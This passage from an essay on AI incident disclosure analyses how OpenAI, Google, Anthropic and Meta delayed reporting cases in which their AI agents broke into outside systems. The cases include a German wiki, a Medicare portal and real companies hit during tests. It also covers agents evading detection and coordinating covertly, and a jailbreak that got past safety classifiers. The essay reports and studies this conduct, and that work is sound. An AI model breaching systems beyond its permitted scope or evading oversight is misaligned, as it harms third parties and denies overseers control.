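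Google did not confirm until 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular then confirmed that all four developers' breaches were part of the same issue, and that it had told the developers in late July. Mercer (2026) reports in *Irregular Won’t Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit* that Irregular declined in early August to say whether anyone else was affected.

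In the third case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). OpenAI first emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The public learned of the breach on 24 September from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who said he was deeply disappointed by the delay (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

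| | Wiki | Irregular's tests | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 24 May to 22 June | April and May | 19 June |
| When the developer knew | Weeks before 4 September, according to two people familiar with it | Late July | By 12 August |
| When the public heard | 4 September, from outside researchers | 30 July (Anthropic), 4 August (OpenAI), by 7 August (Meta), 18 September (Google) | 24 September, from the Australian government |
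| Reason given for the wait | OpenAI treated such behaviour as a research matter, and the industry had no reporting standard | No known public explanation from Google | No known public explanation for the month after 12 August |
| Did the developer say that earlier disclosure would help attackers? | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not |

### Would the details have helped attackers?

The agent had found a real flaw in the Medicare portal, and announcing it before it was repaired would have encouraged other people to look for it. That was a good reason not to tell the public while Services Australia was still checking the portal in mid-September. But it didn't justify leaving Services Australia uninformed for 29 days after OpenAI had written up the incident, because only Services Australia could repair the flaw.

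The first premise is much weaker for Google. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that by 7 August Irregular was saying it had no "current open issues". Three other developers had already described the same mistake in public. Google may have needed longer to establish what Gemini had done, but a short notice in August that it was investigating would have given attackers nothing useful.

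The agents' messages on the wiki included methods for getting round OpenAI's restrictions, and OpenAI could reasonably have argued for keeping those methods private. But disclosing that its agents had taken over a wiki would not have helped anyone carry out an attack. By staying silent, OpenAI also lost the chance to decide how much detail came out first. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published them, and Willison turned the data into a searchable database. OpenAI could have asked the wiki's moderators to help remove the dangerous parts and then published a short account in July.

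### Could the people who needed the details get them?

People can ask for details privately only if they know something has happened. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed. In early September, OpenAI was still notifying parties affected by its models in ways it considered less significant.

Publication of the wiki story prompted volunteers to look for similar activity elsewhere, as Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes. Within days, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI had counted 18 previously undisclosed sites that the agents had used between May and July, according to *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites*. A private warning would easily miss the owners of small, half-abandoned websites, and OpenAI itself may not have known about all the sites.

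Officials also had trouble getting information. After the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The European Commission received a report about the wiki but would not say when. Another congressman, Suhas Subramanyam, told the New York Times that he believed the Hugging Face breach was unprecedented but could not be sure, because reporting was voluntary (article carried by The Indian Express). Lawmakers will find it hard to decide how strictly to regulate something if they don't know how often it happens.

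A private notice can also be overlooked. OpenAI sent its email about Medicare to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear for nine days. A company whose own agent has already broken in should probably phone as well as email, because an inbox like that is better suited to researchers reporting flaws.

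Partial disclosure misled people about the Irregular breaches. Constantin points out that four developers losing control of four models would be a story about what the models can do, whereas one badly configured test environment is a story about managing a supplier. Even now, outsiders can't count the victims. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each described a fictional target that happened to share its name with a real website (Meta's account is in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). None of them named the website, so the three statements may describe attacks on the same company or on three different ones. A shared incident number in all three statements would settle this without identifying anyone.

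Without a dated notice from OpenAI, public databases published wrong dates for the start of the wiki activity. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, gives May 2023. A second entry, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), gives spring 2024. A notice would have given editors something to check these dates against, although news stories had already given the right year.

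### Why did the companies keep quiet?

The third premise barely applies in these cases, because the developers apparently never claimed to be protecting anyone from attackers. When discussing the wiki, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that developers did not intend, "largely as a research question" and reported it in research publications. That is partly fair, since OpenAI had published research on similar conduct by its coding agents. But a moderator can't use research on a general tendency to identify who is vandalising a particular wiki.

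How OpenAI classified an incident also affected how quickly it was disclosed. OpenAI says it handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it the next day. It classified the wiki incident as research, and the Reuters story came 75 days after the first visit to the wiki from OpenAI's network. Senior managers may not have known about the visit at the time.

In a more serious allegation, four people told Seetharaman and Satter that attempts to investigate the agents' behaviour more widely had met resistance inside OpenAI, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. Its spokesperson also said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach. This explains why that report left out the wiki activity, but not why there was no separate report on it. The reporting framework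 OpenAI published on 16 September should at least make it harder to blame future omissions on the lack of a standard.

People sometimes withhold details for reasons other than safety or reputation. A victim may want privacy, or investigators may need time. Staff in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready, so for part of September the government also preferred to wait.

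Publication can be much faster when the parties want it. On 3 August AISI told OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond the limits of one of its tests. OpenAI described the case publicly the next day and linked to AISI's account.

### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face attack, but the terms, set out in METR's report, excluded many questions. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. On 29 July it agreed on seven questions with three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit. One question, which OpenAI had requested, was whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The others covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they had worked together or hidden their actions.

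The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, or the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. Their scope also excluded the agents' earlier use of message boards in training and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

The investigators were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Under their agreement, METR could describe the general terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information.

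An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had supported publication and that the collaboration "sets an important precedent for the industry". METR also called it an excellent precedent, but Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, was less impressed. He told the New York Times that the investigation had covered a small part of the events, and that the agents' break-in at OpenAI was probably more important for judging how serious the events were. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the terms to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage was already gone and investigators had a few days to read thousands of pages of logs.

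A review like this can establish a lot about what the records contain. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. This was some evidence that OpenAI had not chosen which transcripts to share to make itself look good. METR also publicly disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' main motive.

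METR's report can't establish that nothing similar happened elsewhere or show whether OpenAI's repairs will work. It came out on 26 August, nine days before the wiki story. A footnote mentions that OpenAI researchers had described models improvising message boards since at least May, but a reader could not have learned from it that thousands of posts were on a public website.

The short visits probably also made the account less accurate. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that the team's view of the incident changed substantially over the six days, and that they didn't understand the complex way the agents had organised themselves until the last day. If they had left after the planned two days, the published account would have been worse. METR has acknowledged that a full investigation, including how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's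 *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Concern about future access can also affect what outside investigators publish. David Krueger, who studies responsible AI at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups have access entirely at OpenAI's discretion. To its credit, METR acknowledges in a footnote that it knew its report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders, and that this influenced some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. Air accident investigators have legal powers and don't need to be invited back. One commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wanted AI investigators to have the same standing, with control over their own text.

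### Telling the two kinds of secrecy apart

A company that withholds a detail because it is dangerous should be able to explain why and say when that reason will no longer apply. Anthropic does fairly well on this in its account of the Irregular breaches. It promised to release one lightly redacted transcript within a week. It withheld the others to protect the affected organisations and promised to release them once it could, but gave no date. Even a company that cannot foresee a release can set a date to review the decision.

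When a company withholds details from the public, someone independent of the company should be able to read the full text. How useful this is depends on the scope of that person's review, as METR's experience at OpenAI shows.

Readers without special access can check whether a company treats good and bad news evenly. Anthropic reported that its newest model stopped attacking once it realised its target was real. It also reported that an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, realised the same thing and kept attacking. Neither fact would help an attacker, so safety could not have been the reason if Anthropic had left out the second. OpenAI also included some bad news in its Hugging Face report, conceding that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as Metz and Stone reported.

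An incomplete first account is weak evidence of concealment. OpenAI later found that its agents had affected more outside organisations than it had first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). The company may not have known about the others when it gave its first account. If developers expect every correction to count against them, they will wait longer to publish.

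The total number of incidents is the easiest detail to ask for, and it gives an attacker almost nothing. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation, about one in 23,500. Readers therefore know that the three incidents it described were all that the search found. OpenAI's search covered "billions" of runs, according to Information Age, and readers would learn more about the company's models from the number of incidents it found than from a detailed report on any one of them. A total can make a careful company look worse than one that barely searched, so companies should publish it with the number of runs searched and a rough description of the search.

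A company can be embarrassed by a detail and also be right that it is dangerous, so none of this proves a motive. But if the company gives no reason or date, lets no outsider read the text and publishes no totals, the public has little cause to believe it.

### A minimum public record

Some facts are useful to victims and the public but can't be used to carry out an attack. Of the five levels of detail, the first two usually qualify, and so does the cause if the company describes it broadly. The method and the working material don't. It is just as hard to misuse facts about how the company responded, namely who it told, when it told them, and whether the problem is fixed. The minimum record therefore has six entries. The table below fills them in for the Fable 5 jailbreak that Amazon reported and for the wiki, with the wiki column written as OpenAI might have published it in July.

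| Entry | Fable 5 jailbreak | Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Reported on 11 June 2026 | 24 May to 22 June 2026 |
| System | Claude Fable 5 | Internal agents doing timed web research |
| Harm | No confirmed attack by mid-June | More than 15,000 unwanted edits to an outside website |
| Who was told, and when | US officials on 11 June, Anthropic by 12 June | The wiki's moderators and the European Commission, each with a date |
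| Broad cause | The safety classifiers missed one way of asking for security work | Agents could write to websites outside their test |
| State of the fix | New classifier blocks over 99% of attempts | Posting has stopped |

The jailbreak record helps attackers very little, since specialists had already reported jailbreaking Fable 5. But it would not have settled the argument between Anthropic and the government, because it leaves out the results of Amazon's tests. A developer should publish at least the six entries, and more when a case is disputed.

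With the wiki record, other site owners would have known to look for sudden bursts of automated edits. The record leaves out the wiki's name because it would have led readers straight to the agents' workarounds. Volunteers found other sites after learning about this one, and leaving out the name makes such discoveries harder, so OpenAI should add it once the pages are gone. A useful record can be very short. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* describes the wiki case in three sentences without explaining any of the agents' methods, though it links to the researchers' full evidence.

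Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog, told Nolan that US transparency laws do not cover events like these, so for now an American developer would publish such a record by choice.

Publishing even six dull entries could attract attackers, as public warnings about germ weapons may have attracted al-Qaeda. Suppose a record interests ten attackers, 30% of targets are still vulnerable, and 40% of the attackers would have had the idea anyway. Publishing the record would then lead to an estimated 10 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.8 extra attacks, so it is worth publishing if it prevents two equally harmful attacks.

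The objection is stronger when the last entry in the record is "not fixed". On 10 September, a complete public record would have directed attackers to an unrepaired government website. OpenAI could have given Services Australia every entry at once and published a version that didn't name the country or the portal. The objection is stronger still for a new dangerous capability, because its existence may be the most useful thing an attacker could learn. In that case, the developer could give a dated record to an outside body, which would publish it after a fixed period unless it found a reason to wait and put that reason in writing. The developer could ask for more time, but the outside body should decide whether to grant it.
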